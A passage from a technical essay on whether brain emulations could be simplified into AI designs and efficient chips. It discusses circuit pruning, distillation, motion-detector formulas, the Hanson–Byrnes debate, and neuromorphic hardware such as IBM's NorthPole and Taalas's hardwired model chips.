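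The minimum circuit size also depends on how much loss the developer accepts. The three-neuron circuit lost only 0.017 of its rhythm score on average, but 0.332 in the worst of the 32 tests. Adding a fourth interneuron cut the worst loss to 0.004. When Mahdavi and colleagues changed the task, the best circuits they found had 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the input and motor neurons, which the search could not remove, the two circuits used 11 neurons between them and shared only 3. A design pruned for one task may therefore be a poor starting point for another.

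Real flies may not use exactly this circuit. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) describes a second team that traced neural connections and experimented on headless flies. The team identified a five-neuron network that shares just one neuron with the three-neuron circuit and connects to neurons that could make the left and right legs alternate. The simulation never produced that alternation. An engineer can use a working circuit whether or not flies use it, but should be cautious about claiming that it is the fly's own design.

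Pruning makes a neural model smaller without replacing the neurons by anything else. That takes one of the two other methods.

### Distilling the copy

*A survey of model compression techniques* describes distillation as training a smaller network to replicate the performance of the original. The developer runs the neural model on many inputs, records its responses, and adjusts the smaller network until its responses match. Finally, the developer compares the two on inputs the smaller network has never seen. Beniaguev and colleagues did essentially this with a single cortical cell.

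The developer has to choose what to record. Recording whether each of the 127,400 neurons in Shiu and colleagues' fly model fired in each millisecond would give 127 million values per simulated second. A few numbers, such as how far the proboscis extended, might describe the fly's visible behaviour in that second. Most of the internal values are zeros and many of the rest are redundant, but they still contain far more information than the behaviour does.

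They also show where an error starts. If the new network gives the wrong answer, the developer can compare it with the neural model region by region and retrain only the region that went wrong. Behaviour alone doesn't reliably identify that region, because networks that perform similarly can work differently inside. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly vision networks, for example, could do almost equally well on their task while being internally tuned to opposite directions of motion.

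A network trained to reproduce every neuron's activity has to keep something like the neural form, which the developer was trying to drop. A reasonable compromise is to train the network to match the signals that pass between regions, without constraining how it produces them. This works best if the brain has regions that communicate through relatively few connections, though brains did not have to evolve that way.

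A few seconds of behaviour are much easier to distil than several months. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour for a human emulation, a two-second example costs about $22, while a three-month example costs about $86 million. Small errors also have longer to build up over months, and may push the new network into situations its training examples never covered.

Learning makes the problem even harder. Synapses change little in two seconds, so the smaller network can model the brain as a fixed function with some short-term memory. Over three months, experience changes that function. The network would have to copy how the brain changes, and short recordings contain hardly any information about that.

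### Extracting the algorithm

The most ambitious method, extraction, is to work out what the copy computes and write new code for it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of learning from neuroscience using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing a brain. The computational level is the task, the algorithmic level is the procedure for doing it, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. Pruning shrinks the machinery, while distillation keeps the task but may change the procedure. Extraction replaces the machinery entirely and keeps the procedure, or at least the task.

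In the walking circuit, the task is to produce a rhythm whose speed follows a command. The procedure is to build up excitation and cut it off with delayed inhibition. A programmer can do the task with an oscillator:

phase(t + Δt) = phase(t) + 2πfΔt, output = sin(phase)

Setting the frequency f according to the command restores the speed control that pruning removed. This takes one more line of code, but a programmer would write it only if they knew the control was missing. They would then run the oscillator and the neural model with the same commands, including new ones, and revise the code wherever the two differed in a way that mattered.

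This example also shows that an engineer may gain little from the copy. The simulation advanced the explanation of flies, but the mechanism it uncovered was already known. Pugliese and colleagues point out that earlier models of walking used oscillator equations, and that theorists studied minimal rhythm-generating networks of the same general type decades ago.

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues more generally from a similar case. About thirty neurons produce a rhythm in the crustacean stomach, and after decades of work biologists still can't fully explain how. But Byrnes says anyone who needs a rhythm can write it "in one line of Python". Researchers can extract a simpler design without explaining every cell, as long as they can recognise what the circuit is good for.

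That is easy for a rhythm but can be very hard for other circuits, as with the simulated microprocessor that neuroscientists couldn't explain. A running copy would be more useful when a circuit's purpose is less obvious, but extracting an algorithm from it would also be harder.

### The motion detector inferred from a beetle

Insect motion detection may be the clearest case of a neural computation reduced to a formula. According to *Bioinspired Visual Motion Estimation* (2015), Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt arrived at the formula in the 1950s by studying the optomotor response of the beetle *Chlorophanus*, its tendency to turn with moving surroundings. *Optimal local estimates of visual motion in a natural environment* (2018) still cites their 1956 paper.

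Their detector compares two neighbouring light receptors, A and B. If something moves from A to B, B will soon see what A has just seen. The detector therefore delays A's signal by a time τ and multiplies it by B's current signal. Then it subtracts the same calculation with A and B swapped:

R(t) = A(t − τ) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − τ)

Suppose an ordinary spot of light gives a reading of 1 and darkness gives 0.

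| What happens | A(t − τ) × B(t) | A(t) × B(t − τ) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot moves from A to B in time τ | 1 × 1 | 0 × 0 | +1 |
| Spot moves from B to A in time τ | 0 × 0 | 1 × 1 | −1 |
| Steady light on both | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 0 |
| Spot twice as bright moves from A to B in time τ | 2 × 2 | 0 × 0 | +4 |
| Spot takes 2τ to move from A to B | 0 × 1 | 0 × 0 | 0 |

The subtraction keeps steady light from registering as motion. The last two rows show that the detector doesn't measure speed. Doubling the brightness quadruples the output, and the detector misses a spot moving at half speed. More realistic versions replace the sharp delay with a signal that fades gradually, so slow motion still produces a response, though a weaker one.

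The formula discards nearly everything about the neurons and most of the image. Describing what two points in the image have recently looked like takes a hundred or more numbers, but *Features and dimensions* explains that the correlator depends on only four combinations of those numbers.

What can be dropped still depends on the behaviour being modelled. *Biting fly vision and zebra stripes* (2026) uses an array of these detectors to model how a fly approaches a striped surface. Squaring each output measures how much motion there is but loses its direction. A fly decides when to land by whether the image is expanding, so the model also had to keep the signed outputs.

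The correlator can be found without an emulation, or even the study of an animal. *Statistical Mechanics and Visual Signal Processing* derives it as the leading term in an estimate of motion from noisy signals. In *A Similarity-preserving Neural Network Trained on Transformed Images* (2021), a network learned a detector that looks different from the correlator. When its learned filters are slightly idealised, however, its summed output over the whole visual field matches that of Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector.

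The wiring map came about sixty years after the formula and was more useful for correcting the biological account than for replacing the algorithm. A rival detector, named after Horace Barlow and William Levick, uses inhibition to block responses to motion in the wrong direction. *Towards Computational Models and Applications of Insect Visual Systems for Motion Perception* (2019) describes evidence that flies may combine the two mechanisms across three neighbouring inputs. An engineer could have tried that combination without knowing which mechanism flies use.

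### From the cat's cortex to image recognition

Brain research had more influence on image recognition. In papers from 1959 and 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple responded to an edge or bar at a particular angle and position. Complex cells also responded to a particular angle, but across a range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle.

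Kunihiko Fukushima turned this idea into a working program, the Neocognitron, in 1980. Later designers kept parts of it and replaced others.

| Step | Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocognitron, 1980 | Simple and complex cells in alternating layers, each seeing a small area | Spikes, dendrites, feedback from higher areas | The same detector repeated at every position |
| LeCun and colleagues' digit reader, 1989 | Small areas and repeated detectors | Fukushima's way of learning without labels | Training every layer together on labelled examples |
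| AlexNet, 2012 | The same basic layout | Little | More layers, far more images, graphics processors |
| Vision transformer, 2020 | Repeated use of the same weights | Most of the built-in restriction to small areas | Links between all parts of the image, and still more data |

Repeating a detector across the image departed from biology, since a real cortex has to grow or learn a separate set of synapses for each place, but it left far fewer weights to learn. Training all the layers together also departed from biology, and it is probably the main reason the design became useful. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, missing the right label in its five best guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. After training, many of its first-layer detectors resembled the edge detectors that Hubel and Wiesel had found. By 2020, large datasets had made it optional even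 to restrict each detector to a small area of the image.

The Neocognitron was a running model made of simplified neurons, and LeCun and colleagues knew it and built on its layout. It was not an emulation in the strict sense, since Fukushima had no measured circuit to copy. It is the best precedent for the modest version of the staged path, in which a neural model contributes to a design that later departs from biology. It is weaker support for copying real wiring, because the useful part was a principle that two people had inferred from recordings of single cells.

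Simplifying the engineered networks further doesn't necessarily make them less like the brain. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* reports that, in several visual areas, compressed versions of an image network predicted people's brain-scan responses better than the full network did.

### Hanson and Byrnes on how simple a brain can be

The walking rhythm and the motion detector are small, well-defined functions. It is much less clear whether a whole intelligence simplifies in the same way, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts it. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* he argues that an emulation needs good substitutes only for brain cells, which take in signals, change state and send signals out. Ordinary AI needs a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does.

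Hanson bets that brain cells are easier to understand than whole brains. The cells that handle early sight and sound seem to do fairly simple things for the brain, and in most organs the typical cell does something simple for the body. Brains look complex because people do a very wide range of tasks. Even if each task takes only a simple system, the system that does them all may be complicated.

Hanson argues that someone who disagrees has to believe that humans will soon find a design for intelligence far simpler than evolution's, while evolution's design remains tied to cells that no clever modelling can simplify. They also have to believe that every simplification that arose during evolution destroyed the intelligence, even though selection strongly favoured brains that used fewer resources. Hanson finds this combination unlikely.

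Byrnes accepts some of this. He thinks neurons are full of side effects that evolution has sometimes put to use, so a complete account of how a brain works may be out of reach. One of his examples is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a rewirable chip in 1996. It performed a task that seemed impossible with only 37 logic gates, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips.

But Byrnes distinguishes the machinery from what it is useful for. He argues that if a circuit helps an animal, the reason has to be something about the world that people can understand and put into code. He is most confident about the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform learning machine, though he calls this optimism a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might help in 500 situations and hurt in 499 others, with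 no neat rule to extract.

Byrnes has a good answer to the argument from evolution. Evolution modifies brains that already work and can build them only from cells. It couldn't switch to a design that needed a different kind of part, so its failure to find a simpler brain is weak evidence that an engineer would fail too. He gives glia as an example. Removing them would probably break many of the brain's computations, but he expects that evolution would have produced an equivalent circuit if glia had never existed.

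Hanson's best reply is that the rhythm looks simple because someone picked out the simple part of walking. Walking also requires controlling speed, coordinating six legs and adjusting to the ground, and each function the designer restores adds to the code. A brain has an enormous number of such functions, and there may be no short description of them all.

Trained networks suggest that Hanson and Byrnes are each partly right. The procedure that trains a language model is short compared with the billions of numbers it produces, and those numbers are about as hard to understand as Hanson would expect. But developers didn't have to understand or write them, which badly weakens Hanson's assumption that ordinary AI requires people to understand a whole brain. He also wrote when artificial systems could do only a small range of human tasks, which is no longer true. The evidence favours Byrnes on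 the simplicity of learning but not on the legibility of what is learned, and it doesn't show that the cortex uses a similar procedure.

Neither view gives the staged path much support. If Hanson is right, the copy works but is hard to simplify, so the emulation is the final product. If Byrnes is right, researchers can look for the algorithm directly and skip the copy. The staged path requires that a simple design exists but is very hard to find without a working copy to experiment on. That might be true of how the cortex learns, but nobody needed to copy a measured circuit in either the motion or the image case.

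### Mapped circuits as AI designs

Studying a brain circuit's anatomy can lead to a competitive algorithm. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha designed a method for finding similar items in large databases based on the fly's sense of smell. In the fly, about 50 kinds of smell signal spread through sparse, seemingly random connections to some 2,000 neurons, and inhibition silences all but the most active 5%. Their version of this scheme beat a standard method in their tests. This is close to what the staged path is meant to produce, but they needed only a description of the circuit, not a running copy.

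Attempts in 2025 and 2026 to get something similar from whole connectomes have mostly kept the connectome. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring diagram as the architecture of a controller for a simulated fly body, and reports better performance than with rewired, random and standard networks. That would be evidence that the wiring contains something useful for control, but nobody has yet extracted whatever is useful and used it in a controller without the fly's wiring.

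Such advantages can also come from unfair comparisons. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared the fly's motion-vision wiring with random wiring that had the same number of connections. At first the real wiring looked much better, with an error of 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps. But both networks had started from values learned with the real wiring. When both started from scratch, the difference in error practically disappeared. The real wiring still produced slightly less activity, but that advantage also disappeared when the random wiring kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections.

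Dhiman's results are a good reason to distrust weak controls, but they are poor evidence that the wiring is useless. The networks trained for only five or ten steps and ended with errors of about 0.5. If the error is an average over the two numbers that encode direction, a network that always answered zero would also have an error of 0.5, so these networks may not have learned anything. The stricter control also used only 250,000 swaps, which could change at most 500,000 of roughly 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of the "rewired" network was still the fly's own wiring.

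Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues propose a version of the full sequence for sensory systems. They would build models that respond like an animal's sensory system, study them with the tools used to interpret AI, and build what they find into new AI systems. They aim for robustness, meaning good performance on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs. This is a sensible choice, because AI developers can still learn from biological vision in this area and can measure whether adding the extracted feature improves an ordinary network. Mineault and colleagues also give a reason not to go straight to the algorithm: it is hard to predict which properties of the brain are critical.

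## Making the design efficient and manufacturable

A redesign that works in software still has to run on a machine, which determines the cost of each hour of use. The production-pressure premise is that use at scale favours efficient designs that factories can make. Chip makers' practice broadly supports this, but the pressure doesn't always lead to more specialised hardware. Specialised chips cost less to run but are expensive to change, so whether they are worth making depends largely on whether the design has stopped changing.

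### From general processors to custom chips

Engineers can choose among four broad kinds of chip. A general-purpose processor (CPU) reads a list of instructions and carries out a few at a time. It can run any program, but it spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions rather than doing arithmetic. A GPU applies each instruction to many numbers at once, so it spends less energy on this overhead per calculation, as long as the program can keep thousands of arithmetic units busy with the same operation.

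An FPGA contains a grid of small lookup tables and memory blocks, joined by switches. The user loads a configuration that sets the tables and switches, and the chip behaves as one particular circuit. That circuit can give a neuron model its own adders and multipliers, each feeding the next. The switches take up space and slow the signals down, so the same circuit is smaller and faster and uses less power if a factory builds it permanently, as an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC). An ASIC's wiring is fixed, so correcting a mistake means making a new chip.

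Moving from CPUs through GPUs and FPGAs to ASICs usually makes each calculation more efficient but harder to change. The order isn't strict, since a GPU usually handles dense arithmetic more efficiently than an FPGA because the GPU's multipliers are permanent circuits.

A custom chip also has a fixed engineering cost. The developer pays for the design, the checking and the masks (patterned plates that print the circuit onto silicon) before the factory makes a single unit. The chip pays for itself when

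units > fixed engineering cost ÷ saving per unit

Suppose a custom chip costs $100 million to develop and each unit costs $3,000 to buy and power over its working life, while programmable hardware that does the same job costs $8,000 per unit. The custom chip saves $5,000 per unit, so it breaks even at 20,000 units.

| Units | Programmable hardware | Custom chip, one design | Custom chip, new design every 10,000 units |
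|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $80 million | $130 million | $130 million |
| 20,000 | $160 million | $160 million | $260 million |
| 50,000 | $400 million | $250 million | $650 million |

The last column shows what happens if the design keeps changing. Each new version costs another $100 million but saves only $50 million before the next one replaces it, so selling more units never makes up the loss. On programmable hardware, a revision requires only a software update. Because a testbed is meant to be changed, it should run on programmable hardware, even if each version would run far better on its own chip.

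A fly testbed needs about one GPU, far too few to justify a custom chip. A human emulation could pass the 20,000-GPU mark by itself, since storing its synapses alone takes about 34,000 GPUs. That one machine might justify a custom chip, but only if its developers were sure of the design, and developers of a first emulation probably wouldn't be.

GPUs have large fixed costs too, but millions of customers share them. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2008 that scientists were already running calculations on chips developed for computer games, and that emulation could benefit from unrelated demand in the same way. They worried mainly that consumer computing might become less suited to emulation. This has partly happened, because GPU makers now devote much of each chip to dense multiplication that brain simulations can't use.

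### What the 2008 roadmap expected

The roadmap treats special hardware as an optional route to emulation. It cites Markram's 2006 suggestion that FPGAs could be testing grounds for such hardware, and it describes a small working example. In 2005 Weinstein and Lee ran a detailed model of a motor neuron on an FPGA at four times real-time speed, updating 8 million compartments a second, which was about ten times faster than the software version.

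FPGAs also suit developers who don't yet know how much detail a model needs. Adding an ion channel to a software model gives the processor more work at every step, whereas adding one on an FPGA means adding a circuit that works alongside the others, so the model runs at the same speed until the chip is full. Developers can also save space by reducing the precision of the numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that FPGAs are difficult to scale up to large, densely connected networks, which would require new engineering techniques.

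For the production stage, they cite a 2008 study by Wehner and colleagues on high-resolution climate modelling. It estimated that a machine using customised embedded processors, the small low-power kind found in appliances, would cost 24 to 34 times less and use about a hundredth of the power. Such a machine would still run software, so climate scientists could keep revising their model after the purchase.

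Dividing today's emulation costs by 24 or 34 would overstate the saving. The study came before GPUs took over much of scientific computing, and GPUs have probably achieved much of that saving already. A climate model is also easier to divide among small processors than a brain emulation, because each patch of air mostly affects its neighbours, while a neuron can connect to cells on the other side of the brain.

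Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that interest in neural network chips had peaked in the early 1990s because the chips lacked other applications. Under the break-even rule, there were too few units. Companies now have such an application and spend enormous sums on chips for neural networks. But those chips are designed for trained networks, so they suit brain emulation only where the two have the same requirements.

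### Why a brain is hard to manufacture

A chip factory prints circuits on a flat disc of silicon, with one layer of transistors under a limited number of metal wiring layers. In a brain, cells and wires fill the whole volume. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, estimates that the human brain has about 150,000 kilometres of long-range fibres and that the average neuron has about 7,000 outgoing connections. If every connection needed its own metal wire, a flat chip would have room for very few neurons.

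Engineers avoid this by sharing wires. Neurons fire rarely, perhaps once a second on average, while a link on a chip can carry hundreds of millions of signals a second. So the chip can send each spike as a short message containing the address of the neuron that fired, and a table at the other end lists which neurons receive it. A link that carries 100 million messages a second could handle a million neurons even if they all fired 100 times a second. The 7,000 connections are stored as 7,000 table entries instead of being built as separate wires, so the chip needs far fewer wires but more memory.

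Brains have an advantage over ordinary computers in memory because a synapse stores its strength where it uses it. In an ordinary computer, fetching such numbers from separate memory chips takes time and energy, about ten times as much as calculating with them by the preprint's estimate. Designers can put memory on the processor chip instead, but it takes up more space there because the standard on-chip cell uses six transistors to store one bit, while a separate memory chip uses one transistor and a capacitor. A brain needs a large memory close to the arithmetic, but these options offer only a large memory far away or a small one nearby.

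### Whether flat chips rule out a whole brain

The preprint's main claim, which is much stronger, is that emulating a brain on flat silicon is "infeasible at any realistic engineering timescale" because the requirements are 100 to 1,000 times beyond current technology. Its three arguments concern memory speed, wiring and energy.

For memory speed, it multiplies the number of neurons by their firing rate, their connections and the 8 bytes that each synaptic update has to move:

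8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 1 × 7,000 × 8 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second

This is about 1,400 times what one H100 GPU can do, but a developer can buy 1,400 GPUs. The preprint reasonably adds that the updates are scattered around memory, so a GPU might reach only 1 to 10% of its top speed. That raises the number to between 14,000 and 140,000 GPUs. Colossus already had 100,000. The preprint acknowledges in its limitations section that 10,000 to a million GPUs could do the job, which is hard to reconcile with the word "infeasible".

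The wiring argument compares how much traffic can cross the middle of a solid block and of a flat sheet. If each contains N units, the capacity grows as N^(2/3) for the block and N^(1/2) for the sheet, so the block's advantage grows as N^(1/6). For 86 billion neurons the preprint gives this as 660, but the sixth root of 86 billion is about 66. It then multiplies by the 7,000 connections as if they were an extra burden on the flat design, but a solid machine would have to deliver those messages too. A cluster also isn't one flat sheet, because its chips sit in racks and the cables between them run in three dimensions.

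The preprint estimates a power requirement of up to 6 megawatts, compared with 20 watts for the brain. It assumes that an H100 performs only 10¹³ operations a second, about a seventh of its speed on ordinary arithmetic. Correcting this cuts the power for the arithmetic from 6 kilowatts to about 1 kilowatt. Moving the data takes much more power, an estimated 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts, depending on how often the data are already close to the processor. Even 6 megawatts is modest by the standards of AI companies. The chip maker AMD has announced a partnership with Anthropic to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs, over 300 times as much.

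The remaining part of the argument, that GPUs are a very inefficient way to run a brain, seems right. This is a reason to redesign the hardware or the model, as the staged path would predict, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the first copy. The preprint's solution is to stack layers of neuromorphic circuits and connect them with light. Its first device is meant to have a billion neurons and use at most 500 watts, but nobody has built it.

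### IBM's path from TrueNorth to NorthPole

IBM has spent about two decades on brain-inspired computing, and its work looks surprisingly like the hardware half of the staged path. In the conference talk *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time*, IBM chip designer Akopyan (2024) divided this history into a supercomputing era, a TrueNorth era and a NorthPole era. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an early result from the supercomputing era. In 2007, Frye, Ananthanarayanan and Modha used a supercomputer with 4,096 processors to simulate 8 million simple spiking neurons, with 6,300 synapses each, at a tenth of real speed. Dharmendra Modha later led the work on both the TrueNorth and NorthPole chips.

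TrueNorth, a chip released in 2014, implemented spiking neurons directly in silicon. It had a million neurons and 256 million synapses in 4,096 small cores, each with its own memory, and used only about 70 milliwatts. It was already a very coarse version of a brain, with 256 synapses per neuron instead of thousands. It was also expensive to develop. By 2011, DARPA, the American defence research agency, had committed $42 million to the project.

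Spikes save energy when little is happening, because a silent neuron sends nothing, but they are less suited to sending numbers. A chip that represents a value between 0 and 255 by counting spikes may need 255 time steps to send it, while an ordinary chip sends the same value as 8 bits at once. Codes based on the timing of spikes can do better, but the training methods behind most useful networks assume ordinary numbers, so developers have to convert or retrain those networks for a spiking chip.

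NorthPole, which IBM published in 2023, runs ordinary networks directly.

| | TrueNorth | NorthPole |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Spikes | Ordinary numbers, mostly of 2, 4 or 8 bits |
| Timing | No central clock | Clock of 25 to 425 megahertz |
| Memory | Beside the computation, in 4,096 cores | Beside the computation, in 256 cores |
| Transistors | 5.4 billion | 22 billion |
| Manufacturing process | 28 nanometres | 12 nanometres |

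IBM dropped the way neurons signal but kept the way a brain places memory. StatNano (2023) quotes Modha as saying that the main motivation was to "dramatically reduce the potential capital cost of TrueNorth", which makes this a clear example of production pressure shaping a design.

IBM gave up spikes before it got NorthPole's results, but some descriptions of the chip miss this change. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) pictures it among spiking chips, and *The Dimensionality Gap* lists it among chips that run without a central clock. Anyone who relied on these descriptions would wrongly count NorthPole's results as a success for spikes.

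### How much NorthPole gained

*Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, the paper that introduced NorthPole, tested the chip on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images. Compared with a GPU, NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per unit of energy and 5 times as many per second per transistor, and it returned an answer in 1/22 of the time. StatNano identifies the GPU as Nvidia's V100. It also says that NorthPole took up a fifth of the area, but this looks like a misreading of the per-transistor figure, since NorthPole measures 800 square millimetres, about the same as a V100.

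NorthPole and the V100 are made with comparable 12-nanometre processes, so the comparison is a fair test of the two designs. But it's a poor guide to what someone should have bought in 2023, because the V100 dates from 2017 and Nvidia was by then selling the much more advanced H100. Some of NorthPole's advantage also came from low-precision numbers, which newer GPUs can use as well. And because the comparison is with a GPU rather than TrueNorth, we can't tell from it how much IBM gained by dropping spikes.

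To get these results, IBM had to fit the whole network on the chip. *NorthPole HPEC VPX* (2024) describes the chip taking in an image, running the entire network without direction from another processor, and returning the answer. NorthPole has 224 megabytes of memory, which would take about half of its transistors if it uses the standard six-transistor cell. ResNet-50 fits easily in this memory, but large language models are too large for it.

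DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, dealt with this by spreading each model over many single-chip cards. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs 84 cards, two for each of its 40 layers and four for the output. At 4 bits per parameter, the model occupies only 4 gigabytes, a small fraction of a single H100's memory. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 440 cards.

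The resulting system is very fast but serves a small number of people. A rack of 288 cards uses 30 kilowatts and runs three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, each serving 28 users. Each user gets a new token (a word or piece of a word) every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 360 a second. DeBole and colleagues report that the number of users depends on how much chip memory is left for the text of their conversations.

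NorthPole's fast memory would suit a brain simulation. At 13 terabytes a second, the chip can read all the memory in its cores in about 15 microseconds, while an H100 needs about 25 milliseconds to read all of its memory. A simulation that updates every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds would therefore be limited by memory speed on a GPU but not on a chip like NorthPole. The fly's 2 gigabytes of synapses would fit on 11 chips. A human brain would take about 14 million, compared with 9 million GPUs to run the same simulation in real time. The NorthPole cards would use perhaps an eighth of the power, though someone would first have to redesign the chip to run neuron equations.

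NorthPole is still a research prototype, and IBM left part of the design open to change. The arithmetic is fixed in the main chip, but communication with the other cards and the host computer is handled by an FPGA on each card, which engineers can reprogram.

This lineage is weaker evidence for the staged path as a whole, though, than it first appears. IBM's simulated neurons never did anything that the later chips had to preserve. NorthPole runs networks that other people trained in the usual way, so only a layout carried over from the brain. Other companies, such as Cerebras and Groq, reached a similar layout without starting from neurons. Their chips are built for ordinary AI and hold a network's parameters in on-chip memory. The advantage of keeping memory nearby is obvious from the time and energy it takes to move data.

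### Loihi and SpiNNaker2

Unlike NorthPole, Intel's Loihi chips still use spikes and can change synaptic strengths on the chip while running. The first Loihi came out in 2017 and the second in 2021. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of the second-generation chips in a research machine called Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A mouse has about one-sixteenth as many neurons but more synapses, roughly 220 billion. Neuron counts therefore make neuromorphic machines look much closer to real brains than they are.

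SpiNNaker, which began at the University of Manchester, instead simulates neurons in software on a very large number of small general-purpose processors, linked by a network designed for short spike messages. Researchers can therefore change the neuron model by changing the program. Its successor, SpiNNaker2, has 152 processors on each chip, and the Dresden company SpiNNcloud sells complete machines. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States installed Hala Point in 2024 and a SpiNNaker2 machine with about 175,000 processors in 2025.

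These machines are testbeds in the staged path's sense. Their users want to experiment with spiking networks, so keeping the neurons makes sense. Even so, both lines have moved somewhat towards ordinary AI. A spike on Loihi 2 can carry a whole number instead of only signalling that a neuron fired, and SpiNNaker2 has extra circuits for the multiplications that ordinary networks use. IBM went further in the same direction.

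### Chips that contain one trained model

A manufacturer can go beyond an ordinary ASIC and build the trained network into the chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) describes how Taalas, a Canadian startup founded in 2023, uses transistors to encode a model's parameters and the path that data takes through them. The chip doesn't have to fetch the parameters from memory because its circuits already contain them.

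According to Taalas, its first chip, HC1, has 53 billion transistors and runs Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B at over 17,000 tokens a second for each user. The chip has fewer than seven transistors per parameter, including those that do the arithmetic. Ordinary on-chip memory would use nearly that many to store a single bit. The chip is compact partly because its parameters are compressed. They have only 3 or 6 bits each, according to *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026).

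The company's claim to be nearly nine times faster than Cerebras calls for some caution. Taalas tested its own chip but took the Cerebras figures from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The claim also concerns speed per user, and a slower machine may produce more in total by serving many more people at once. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the chip's cost at about three-quarters of a cent per million tokens, while Cerebras was charging 10 cents for the same model in February 2026. The article's figures for a model with 671 billion parameters come from a simulation. At HC1's density, such a model would need more than 80 chips, each containing a different part.

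The main drawback, shown in the last column of the invented table, is that the model is hard to change. iXBT's *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that switching to a new model means making a new chip, which takes about two months. Customers can fine-tune the old model by adding small sets of extra parameters, but they can't replace it. When Taalas announced HC1 in February 2026, the model inside it was already 19 months old.

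AMD evidently thinks some models will stay in use long enough. In August 2026 it agreed to buy Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, $1.4 billion of which depends on conditions, and it has since completed the purchase. But AMD plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its GPUs, and according to iXBT it hasn't announced which products will contain the technology or when. AMD expects GPUs to remain most of the market because they can run new models, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor*.

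A fixed-model chip would suit a frozen emulation very well because nothing in the emulation changes, but it wouldn't work for a generic brain, which still has to learn. A manufacturer could build in the firing rule, the learning rule and perhaps some inherited wiring, but the synaptic strengths would have to stay in rewritable memory. Those strengths take up most of the space, so a machine that learns as a brain does would benefit much less from this kind of manufacturing than a finished language model does.

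### Neuromorphic chips and GPUs in 2026

No spiking chip appears to compete with GPUs in 2026 on any large general task, whether training a leading model or running one for the public. Loihi and SpiNNaker2 are more promising for small jobs in which little happens most of the time, such as monitoring a sensor. NorthPole comes closest to competing with GPUs because it can run language models of a useful size, but IBM designed it only to run networks, not to train them, and it isn't sold as a rival to GPUs. It counts as neuromorphic only if its layout is enough to qualify it.

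This evidence doesn't rule out spiking hardware. Manufacturers have invested far more in GPUs, and nearly all the leading networks were designed for them, so spiking chips have to compete on tasks that suit GPUs. They could compare much better if someone found a very capable network that relied on sparse spikes.

Developers of a sparse network would probably have to prove its worth on GPUs, because few people would pay for a custom chip before knowing that the network worked. On GPUs, it would look slow and expensive next to networks built from dense multiplication. This gives anyone simplifying a neural model a strong reason to convert it to dense multiplication, even if a sparser design would run better on hardware that nobody has built yet.

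## Engineering precedents for copying first and redesigning later

The staged path sounds plausible partly because engineers seem to have followed similar routes before. Aeroplane designers studied birds, and chemists turned cocaine into a safer anaesthetic. IBM's new computers of the 1960s ran programs written for its old ones, and Bitcoin miners moved a calculation from ordinary processors to custom chips. For each case, one can ask whether engineers made a copy first, whether the copy was a cheap testbed, what behaviour carried over, and what drove the redesign. The anaesthetic comes closest to the staged path, while the aeroplane, probably the most familiar example, fits it rather badly.

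### Birds, gliders and a wind tunnel

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal published *Bird Flight as the Basis of Aviation* in 1889. To find out whether a person could fly by flapping, he built a pair of pedal-driven wings and measured their lift. Lilienthal Guide's *The flapping-wing-apparatus of Altwigshagen near Anklam* reports a lift of 40 kilograms at full effort, well short of a man's weight.

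His fixed-wing gliders did much better. According to the Otto Lilienthal Museum's *The aeroplane models of Lilienthal*, his 1891 glider covered about 80 feet, and later flights from a 200-foot hill reached 800 feet. But he still wanted to flap, and from 1893 he worked on a glider with flapping wings and a small engine driven by carbon dioxide. The first results were discouraging. He built a larger flapping machine in 1896, the year he died in a gliding accident, and probably never tested it. The design that copied birds most closely was therefore less successful than the one without flapping. The museum also quotes an 1893 article in which he called the human imitation of a wing "a poor instrument", though he expected practice to improve it.

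Wilbur and Orville Wright took one important idea from birds. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), a letter to an engineer who had built gliders, Wilbur explained that buzzards seem to recover their balance by twisting their wing tips in opposite directions. He planned to twist his own machine's wings the same way and had already tried this on models with about 15 square feet of wing. It worked well on the full-sized gliders too. Within about fifteen years, though, aircraft designers had mostly replaced twisting wings with hinged flaps, which no bird has.

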